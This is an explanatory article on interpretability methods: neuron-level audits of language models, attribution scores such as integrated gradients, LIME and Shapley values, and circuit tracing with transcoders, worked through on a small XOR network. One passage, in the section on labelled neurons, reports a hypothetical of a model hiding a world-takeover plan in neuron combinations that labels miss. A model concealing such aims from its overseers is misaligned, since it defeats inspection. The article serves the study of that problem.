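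Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under the superposition account, a smaller network should mix more unrelated features. He reports that the small networks instead used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. Both results count against superposition as the main cause in this family of image classifiers, though they rest on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret.

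### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata's essay bases its estimates for language models on what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" mainly do a single job, though many also have minor related jobs. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. ReLU neurons have only one pole, since their activations are never negative. A neuron in Qwen3-32B computes two weighted sums. One of them, the gate, passes through a function that stays close to zero for negative numbers, and the neuron multiplies the result by the other sum, which can have either sign. So the same neuron can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. The audit counts these as two poles, and a neuron with one role for each sign contributes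 two clean poles even if the roles are unrelated. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have two clean poles.

The percentage also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata's "Titanic" neuron activates strongly for the ship and weakly for other voyages and steam engines, so counting weak activations makes it look less specific. The audit's tool made mistakes too. Because it examined only the preceding text, it listed some of the Titanic neuron's predictions that the next word was "boat" as unrelated jobs. There is also no single right way to decide what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages should count once or twice.

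Cammarata mentions all of this in a footnote and advises against relying on a single score. He cut the number from a draft but restored it because early readers wanted at least a rough figure. In the smaller sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, which is a weaker claim than saying each neuron has one main function.

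### From 1.7% to 90%

Much of the excitement about the essay came from comparing this 90% with an older figure. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That year, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reported that the median neuron in a small one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, meaning the human rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

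The two percentages measure different things. In the 2023 project, one language model wrote a description of a neuron, and a simulation used it to predict the neuron's activation on each word. A neuron counted as interpretable only if the predictions closely tracked the real activations. The 2026 audit tested whether a pole has one main job. Knowing that a neuron is mainly about the *Titanic* may not be enough to predict its activation on individual words well. The audit also used better tools, counted poles instead of neurons, and examined a newer, much larger model.

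The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata re-examined this model with modern AI tools and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. About 68 points of the difference therefore appeared without any change in the model, and must come from better tools and a different standard. At most the last 20 points could reflect cleaner models. The evidence doesn't show how much of the 68 points comes from better tools and how much from the different standard, so we can't say how much progress there has been.

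Critics attacked this standard first. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The dispute is partly about words, since the cat-and-car neuron behaves the same way whatever one calls it, but the definition matters when someone has to predict a neuron's behaviour from its description.

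### Predicting a neuron from its description

Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), reports tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues considered three ways neurons could have been bad units of analysis: single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to things that no short description covers, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

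They first tested how much of the neurons' activity matters. For each token, they kept the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, for example, the typical probability the model gave the correct next token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. This supports Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations, at least for average performance. The effect on a few unusual texts could still be large even though the average rise in loss was small.

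They then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to their causes and their effects on later neurons. Most neurons had a single mode or one whose effect far outweighed that of the others. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but claim that the modes are few enough to list.

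Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description can be too broad and still score well. The description "Colorado" would do so even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's ski resorts, since random passages rarely mention the state at all. High accuracy on this test also doesn't guarantee accurate results when searching a large collection. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires, then among a million passages the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so the neuron would fire in fewer than 2% of the flagged passages.

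The simulation test is harder. Researchers switch off a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back activations that another model has guessed, token by token, from the neuron's description. The guesses recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored in the test, counting only the range where the neuron is strongly active. If switching off a neuron did 100 units of damage and at most 80 could be restored, the guesses would recover about 58. This is still an impressive result for a short English description, and it resembles the 2023 measure more closely than the 90% figure does.

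The agents' descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised the known examples would be unlikely to allow this, so the descriptions capture something that drives the neuron, though a neuron can have other triggers that its description omits.

### What a neuron adds to the output

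All the descriptions of the cat-and-car neuron concern what makes it fire. A neuron also has an effect, which is easy to state in a language model. Each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. Researchers call this "writing" to the stream. In the small network, h1 writes +1 to the output for each unit of activation and h2 writes −2.

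Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used a neuron's effect on the model's output to revisit three older objections. Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name "John". But in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John" as the next token.

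The first objection was that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron can fire on unrelated subjects without contributing two concepts at once. The John neuron fires on text about both passwords and scripture, so someone who knew only that it had written "John" couldn't tell which subject the text was about. An explanation would need to state both what caused the neuron to fire and what effect the firing had.

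Another objection was that a network represents a concept differently from layer to layer, so a reading from one layer would be useless in the next. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. The last objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still make sense of which neurons were involved.

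None of these results rules out superposition in language models. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. At most 1,600 directions in that stream can be at right angles to one another. If a large share of the neurons write different things, their contributions must overlap, just as the five arrows overlap in the plane. A model can have both clean neurons and a superposed residual stream, so part of the disagreement goes away once people specify which part of the network they mean.

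### The number of neurons behind one word

Even if every neuron had a good label, the number of labels could be a problem. Tigges and colleagues' figure of 92.2% comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an unreviewed study posted on 28 November, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss each time and counted how many neurons a model had to keep for each token. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons, and the smallest 37.9%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it had to keep about 20 times as many. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network.

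| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At two seconds per label, someone would need nearly eight hours to read the labels for one token in the smallest Gemma model, and six and a half days in the largest. The labels may still be good, but this weakens the hope that larger models will be easier to understand because their neurons are more specific. The count is a rough upper limit, because it covers everything the model needs to predict text well in general. Explaining one decision may involve far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai credits earlier work by the research organisation Transluce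 with showing that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful.

The study also qualifies the 92.2% figure. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the Goodfire model has a shared expert that is always active, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, rather than the 7.8% that the original figure implied. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%. The neurons that matter are still a small minority, so the main conclusion holds.

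Perhaps more importantly, inneratom-ai also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so some of the apparent selectivity may come from the sorting rather than the neurons. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the effect may be weaker there. Nobody had replied to the post a day after it appeared. inneratom-ai has promised a further study to test the 90% claim directly.

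### From labelled neurons to explained decisions

One practical test is whether labelled neurons help detect something people care about. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by what makes them fire and what they write, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the neuron labels are informative, and using them doesn't require collecting examples. The shortfall is unsurprising, since training didn't shape the neurons to match anyone's definition of "harmful".

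Known kinds of harm are also easier to detect than unknown ones. testingthewaters (2026) replied to both Goodfire pieces on 14 November in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, noting that an original purpose of this research was to find problematic behaviour before anyone had seen it. Descriptions written from a neuron's strongest activations on ordinary text may not cover unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers illustrate the risk, since they were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differed much more on altered ones. Shone and Dunlap themselves cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. Goodfire's agents partly address this problem by writing new text to activate a neuron, but they can only try the inputs they come up with.

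Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that someone may understand part of what a neuron does without any guarantee that nothing is missing. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, which neither neuron's label would reveal. With 286,000 neurons in use for a single token, there are about 41 billion pairs to consider, before counting larger groups.

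The small network has the same difficulty and is simple enough to check. Its neurons have accurate labels, with h1 counting the inputs that are on and h2 detecting that both are on. If the output weight of h2 changes from −2 to −1, the four outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the network computes "at least one" instead of "exactly one". Both neurons fire as before and keep their labels, but the decision for two active inputs changes from 0 to 1.

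## How much do scores for each input explain?

A rejected loan applicant may want to know which of their details led to the decision, which they couldn't learn from even a perfect label for every neuron. Attribution scores address that question directly, for example with +0.3 for income and −0.2 for missed payments, or with a heat map over an X-ray. The best-known methods are gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values. They give different scores even for the small XOR network, with only two inputs and two hidden neurons. Most of the calculations below use the last row of its table, where both inputs are on and the output is 0.

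### The slope at the input

The gradient gives each input xi a score, ∂f/∂xi, which is how fast the output f changes when xi changes slightly and the other inputs stay the same. With both inputs on, both hidden neurons are active, so raising x1 by a small amount raises h1 and h2 by that amount. The output is h1 − 2·h2, so its slope with respect to x1 is 1 − 2 = −1. The same holds for x2, so each input scores −1.

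This is exactly right for small changes. It also happens to be right for switching off one input, which raises the output from 0 to 1. But adding the two slopes predicts an output of 2 when both inputs are off, and the true output is 0.

A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

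### Adding up slopes along a path

Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline r that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. It averages the slope along the straight line from r to x and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

score of input i = (xi − ri) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (r + α(x − r)) dα

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1. In practice, a computer takes the slope at points along the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough.

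The scores always add up to f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness. For the small network, the slope along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 1 until both inputs reach one half and −1 after that. The two halves cancel, so both inputs score 0.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is (0.5, 0.5), like a grey image instead of a black one, the slope is −1 all the way and each input scores −0.5. An input that equals its baseline always scores 0, so with a black baseline the black pixels of a beetle get no credit for the answer "beetle".

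### Fitting a simple formula nearby

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, doesn't need slopes. It switches parts of the input off at random, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of a photograph, and records what the network does with each altered copy. It then fits a simple formula g to those results and presents g's weights as the explanation. The formula is the one that minimises

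Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas, for example by allowing at most ten words.

For the small network at (1, 1), LIME has only four copies to consider. If π halves with each input switched off, the best linear formula is 0.89 − 0.33·z1 − 0.33·z2, so each input scores −0.33. If all copies count equally, both scores are 0, and if π falls tenfold with each input switched off, both are −0.82. LIME's scores therefore depend on how fast π falls, and the network does not determine that rate.

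The formula also fits badly, giving 0.22 for the input being explained and 0.89 for (0, 0), when the network gives 0 for both. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation even close to the input, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. Formulas about parts of an input also cannot explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia photographs "retro", because no single patch is responsible.

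### Sharing out the difference

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players. The players here are the n inputs, and v(S) is the network's output when only the inputs in the set S are "present". The score of input i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. This is the same as adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change that i makes. The widely used SHAP software estimates these values by sampling, because 20 inputs already have about a million sets.

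To apply the formula, someone has to decide what the network receives in place of an absent input. Suppose both inputs are on. If absent inputs are set to zero, adding x1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its score is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. If we instead average the output over "on" and "off" for each absent input, the output is 0.5 when neither or only one input is known, and 0 when both are known. Each input then scores (0 − 0.5)/2 = −0.25.

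| Method | Both inputs on, output 0 | Only x1 on, output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1, −1 | no single slope |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| LIME, π halving with each switch | −0.33, −0.33 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley, absent means zero | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley, absent means averaged | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

These numbers are all correct, but each method measures something different. The gradient measures how a small change in an input would affect the output. Shapley values with a zero baseline divide the difference between this output and the output with every input set to zero, which is 0 − 0 for the last row. With averaging, they divide the difference from the average output, which is 0 − 0.5 for that row. The two inputs play identical roles there, so any method that divides the total fairly must give each of them half. The choice of baseline therefore determines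 their scores, regardless of how the network computes the output.

When only x1 is on, the zero baseline gives all the credit to x1 and none to x2, even though the output is 1 partly because x2 is off. Averaging gives x2 its share of the credit because it compares x2 being off with other values it might have had.

Both versions of the Shapley value use only the outputs for on/off inputs, so they can't distinguish the counting network from the comparing one. No pair of numbers in the table represents "exactly one". Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out interactions between inputs and the logic the network uses. Stan and colleagues describe highlighted pixels and inputs as "shallow insights" for someone who wants the reasoning.

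### Credit for inputs the network ignores

A third way to fill in absent inputs is to use only values that are realistic given the known inputs. This is attractive because inputs in real data are often related, and other methods may give the network unrealistic combinations, such as a toddler who is retired. But this conditional method can give credit to an input that the network never uses.

Suppose the data contain a third input, x3, that always equals x1 and that the small network does not use. Suppose also that x1 and x2 are unrelated and each is on half the time. With all three on, the conditional scores are −0.08 for x1, −0.33 for x2 and −0.08 for x3. Because x3 reveals the value of x1, it receives half of the credit for that information.

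In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model did not use seven of its ten inputs, but all seven received non-zero conditional scores. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model uses a forbidden input, such as race. The scores are a reasonable measure of what knowing someone's race reveals about the model's output, but they are misleading as evidence of whether the model uses race.

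The name "SHAP" can refer to any of several versions, which differ in how they fill in absent inputs. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) notes that the TreeSHAP software implements a version that fills in absent inputs without regard to the known ones.

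Advocates of Shapley values and integrated gradients often defend each method with a proof that it alone satisfies certain reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the Shapley proof doesn't determine v, so it is compatible with all of these versions. For integrated gradients, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers corrected claims with different conditions. Even a sound proof would show only that a method is consistent with its conditions, which may not be the ones a user needs.

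### Do the scores depend on what the network learned?

Attribution scores are hard to test because nobody knows the correct scores for most networks. One could delete the highest-scoring pixels and check whether the network's confidence falls, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that it might fall only because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the minimum requirement that a heat map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the output end. They ran similar tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the examples,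 and compared their heat maps with those of networks trained on correct labels.

The heat maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which uses slopes at a late layer to highlight regions, changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the slopes, produced nearly the same heat map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple tool that outlines objects in a picture without using a trained network.

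When Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients and kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. The maps stay similar because the method multiplies an average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, every black background pixel scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the outline of a bright digit survives even in an untrained network. A heat map that outlines the right object is therefore weak evidence that the network used that object.

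*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, reporting that the outcome depends on the task. It uses pictures containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. A network trained to name the digit and another trained to name the shape should then produce different maps for the same picture. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this test. So guided backpropagation can apparently locate the relevant object among several, but the concern remains for pictures with only one.

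Developers still use the randomised-weight check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier and reports that the maps changed as they should. But passing is only a minimum requirement, because a program that turned the weights into random-looking dots would also pass, since its output would change with the weights.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy had counted towards the denial according to one method and against it according to another.

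Krishna and colleagues then used four datasets to compare six methods: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For a network that sorted news texts by topic, they ranked the 11 most important words according to each method and compared the lists in pairs. In most cases, two lists had the same word at fewer than 10% of ranks. Random rankings of a typical 44-word text would match at about 2% of ranks, so the methods agreed more than chance would predict, but too little to be interchangeable.

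On the COMPAS data, the methods seemed to agree better about which five of the seven inputs mattered most. This is a weak result, because any two such lists share at least three inputs. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.

The pattern on the COMPAS data suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the methods measuring different things. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and both measure slopes. Integrated gradients agreed with gradient times input, and both multiply a slope by the size of the input. The strong disagreements were between these two groups. In the small network, two methods give x1 scores with opposite signs, and both are correct. With x1 fully on and x2 half on, integrated gradients from (0, 0) give x1 a score of +0.33, because increasing x1 raised the output overall along the path from (0, 0). The gradient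 is −1, because raising x1 any further would lower the output.

Agreement between methods also depends on the units they score. On photographs, LIME and SHAP scored whole patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90 with each other, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

Users rarely have a principled way to choose between methods that disagree. In a follow-up survey, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said that the person didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree on them. But agreement doesn't show that the scores are right, because two methods would also agree if both traced the edges in a picture.

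### A proof that scores can be as bad as guessing

A rejected applicant may care more about whether a higher income would help than about how credit is divided among the inputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete scores can't be relied on to show whether it would.

A single input is enough to illustrate the idea. Suppose model A outputs x, while model B outputs 3x until x reaches one half and then falls with a slope of −1. Both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score at x = 1 to be 1 for both models. But raising x slightly from there increases A's output and decreases B's, so someone who sees only the score can't tell which will happen.

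The theorem extends this to many inputs by adding a condition called linearity. If a model adds up a separate formula for each input, an input's score must depend only on its own formula. Integrated gradients and SHAP, as Bilodeau and colleagues define it, satisfy both conditions. Any rule that turns a score into a verdict of "raising this input helps" or "raising it hurts" has one guaranteed chance of being right when raising helps and another when raising hurts. These two chances add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

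The first main assumption is that inputs can vary continuously around the case in question and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. The second is that the kind of model is flexible enough to behave in any of the relevant ways near the input while varying freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and the usual methods work for them.

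The theorem covers the worst case among all the models a network could represent, and training might avoid the troublesome ones. It also doesn't apply to the gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for small enough changes, or to LIME, whose scores don't have to add up to a particular total. Complete scores can still be a correct account of the difference from the baseline.

To see whether training helps, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the three image datasets. The image tests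 may be unfairly hard because a single pixel rarely matters much, but that can't explain the poor results on tables.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs to find out. This is reliable but can take many runs. In their example, checking whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of detecting a small effect, even if the output can't change faster than the input.

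### Catching a classifier that uses the wrong cue

The best argument for attribution scores is that they have exposed real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages in an atheism newsgroup from messages in a Christianity newsgroup. It was right on 94% of test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

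They then tested the classifier on 819 web pages about each subject, and its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the newsgroup messages, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%. This is strong evidence because the test, which didn't rely on LIME, found the fault that LIME's scores had suggested. The classifier wasn't a deep network, but Sundararajan and colleagues report a similar success with one that predicted the activity of molecules. They found a flaw in the network's design after integrated gradients gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours.

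A better-known example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues planted this fault to see whether people would notice it, by choosing 20 training photographs in which only the wolves had snow. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that replacing a patch of snow with its average colour, to remove it, leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow. LIME could therefore underestimate the snow's importance.

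These successes are compatible with the impossibility theorem because a suspicious score only has to prompt a test. But a score near zero for "Posting", or any other word, wouldn't have shown that the classifier ignored it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew this kind of conclusion, treating Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

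### Words in a prompt

Text avoids some of the problems of images, since a word means more than a pixel and can be deleted outright. Early results for integrated gradients were encouraging. Sundararajan and colleagues tested the method on an English-to-German translation system and found that the scores mostly linked "und" to "and" and "morgen" to "morning". Their baseline replaced each word's list of numbers with zeros, which they admit corresponds to no real text.

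A language model also makes a separate decision for each token of its answer, so scoring 1,000 prompt tokens for a 100-token answer gives 100,000 scores. Integrated gradients would require 10,000 to 100,000 slope calculations for that answer if each token took 100 to 1,000 steps, the number the translation system needed. The user would still have to combine the scores, and the prompt token that matters most for one word of the answer may be irrelevant to the next.

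The large comparisons provide little evidence about which method works best here. Krishna and colleagues' text classifier was an LSTM, a design that transformers have largely replaced. Bilodeau and colleagues tested no text, but their advice to query the model directly still applies. Someone can test whether a sentence in a prompt affected the answer by removing it and comparing the probability of the original answer with and without it. The result is faithful by construction for that one change, and the only baseline it needs is the shortened prompt.

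Removing one sentence at a time can still miss a cause. If two sentences state the same fact, the answer may stay the same when either one is removed, so both would seem irrelevant. Removing them together would show that the answer depends on them, but a prompt of 30 sentences has 435 pairs and over a billion possible combinations. Knowing how the network combines its inputs helps identify which combinations are worth trying.

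## Can the steps inside a network be traced from input to answer?

When both inputs of the small XOR network are on, integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each a score of 0. These scores don't show that h1 adds 2 to the output and h2 subtracts 2. To recover steps like these, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of a network's units and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that labelling the units is not enough, because labels describe activations in isolation, while many behaviours depend on components in several layers acting together.

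### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers choose the units, estimate how strongly each one influences the next, discard the weak connections, and test what remains by changing an activation and watching the output. Sawant and Krejčí describe this as a cycle because researchers revise the units or their supposed roles when a test fails.

Researchers can separate explanations that agree on every ordinary input by overwriting a value inside the network with one recorded from another run, a technique called activation patching. For the small network, one explanation might be that h1 detects "at least one input is on", h2 detects "both are on", and the output is 1 when the first is true and the second is false. This fits all four rows of the table. To test it, we can run the network with only x1 on and record h1, which is 1, then run it with both inputs on but overwrite h1 with the recorded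 1. At least one input is on in both runs, so under this explanation the output should stay at 0. Instead it falls to 1 − 2 = −1, as it should if h1 counts the inputs that are on.

Patching every connection in a large network takes a very long time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how others automated the search, running the model once per step, and then reduced the computation by using gradients to estimate the effects. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) argues that such methods are often still slow or inaccurate, and instead calculates each component's contribution from a set of equations.

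The result also depends on what "switching off" a unit means. With both inputs on, setting h2 to 0 raises the small network's output to 2. Setting h2 to 0.25, its average over the four input combinations, raises the output to only 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues cite work showing that common measures of a circuit's faithfulness are very sensitive to such choices.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

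Researchers who distrust single neurons because of superposition can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find other units for a circuit. It takes the list of activations h from one layer, turns it into a longer list of feature activations a, and tries to rebuild h from them:

a = ReLU(W₁h + b)

ĥ = W₂a

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ aᵢ

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each feature has its own column in W₂, an arrow of length 1 that shows what the feature contributes to ĥ. Without the fixed length, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the arrows to compensate.

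The hidden activations of the small network are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). An SAE with two features could copy the two neurons, which would make the penalty for the last row (2 + 1)λ = 3λ. Its features could instead point along (1, 0) and (2, 1). The last row then needs only the second feature, at an activation of √5, so its penalty falls to about 2.24λ. Both versions can rebuild every row exactly, so the second is preferred for its lower penalty. Its features mean "exactly one input is on" and "both inputs are on".

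Those labels are accurate, but no hidden neuron in the network stands for "exactly one". The SAE shows what can be read from the activations, which isn't necessarily how the network uses them. Ameisen and colleagues consider SAEs a poor fit for circuits because SAEs decompose representations rather than computations.

A transcoder instead imitates a computation. It receives the input of an MLP layer (the part of a transformer that contains the neurons) and tries to produce that layer's output, again with few active features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its training objective is

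Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here y is the true output of an MLP layer, ŷ is the imitation, ‖wᵢ‖ is the overall size of what feature i writes, and c is a constant. The first sum covers all layers and the second covers all features. The function tanh levels off, so the penalty grows little when an already strongly active feature becomes stronger.

A transcoder can match a network's outputs but compute them differently. Suppose we train one to imitate the whole small network on its four inputs. If it copies the counting network, the amounts its features write, ignoring signs, add up to 1, 1 and 4 on the three rows with an active input. If it learns the comparing network, they add up to 1, 1 and 0. Both versions match the outputs exactly, but the penalty is lower for the comparing one, with or without tanh. We would then wrongly conclude from the transcoder that the network compares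 its inputs, when it actually counts them.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by making the transcoder match every layer rather than just the final output. Varied data would help in the small example, because the two networks disagree when both inputs are one half.

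### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace how a language model arrived at one token of its output. They first replaced the model's MLP layers with a transcoder. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, about 88 of which were active per token. With this replacement, the model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure.

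A 50% match is too low to explain individual answers, so for each prompt the researchers add "error nodes" containing whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from one token to another, at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because of these corrections.

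The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from node s to node t is

A = aₛ · w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection between them. The connections into a feature add up to its total input. In the small network with both inputs on, the connections into the output have strengths of +2 and −2.

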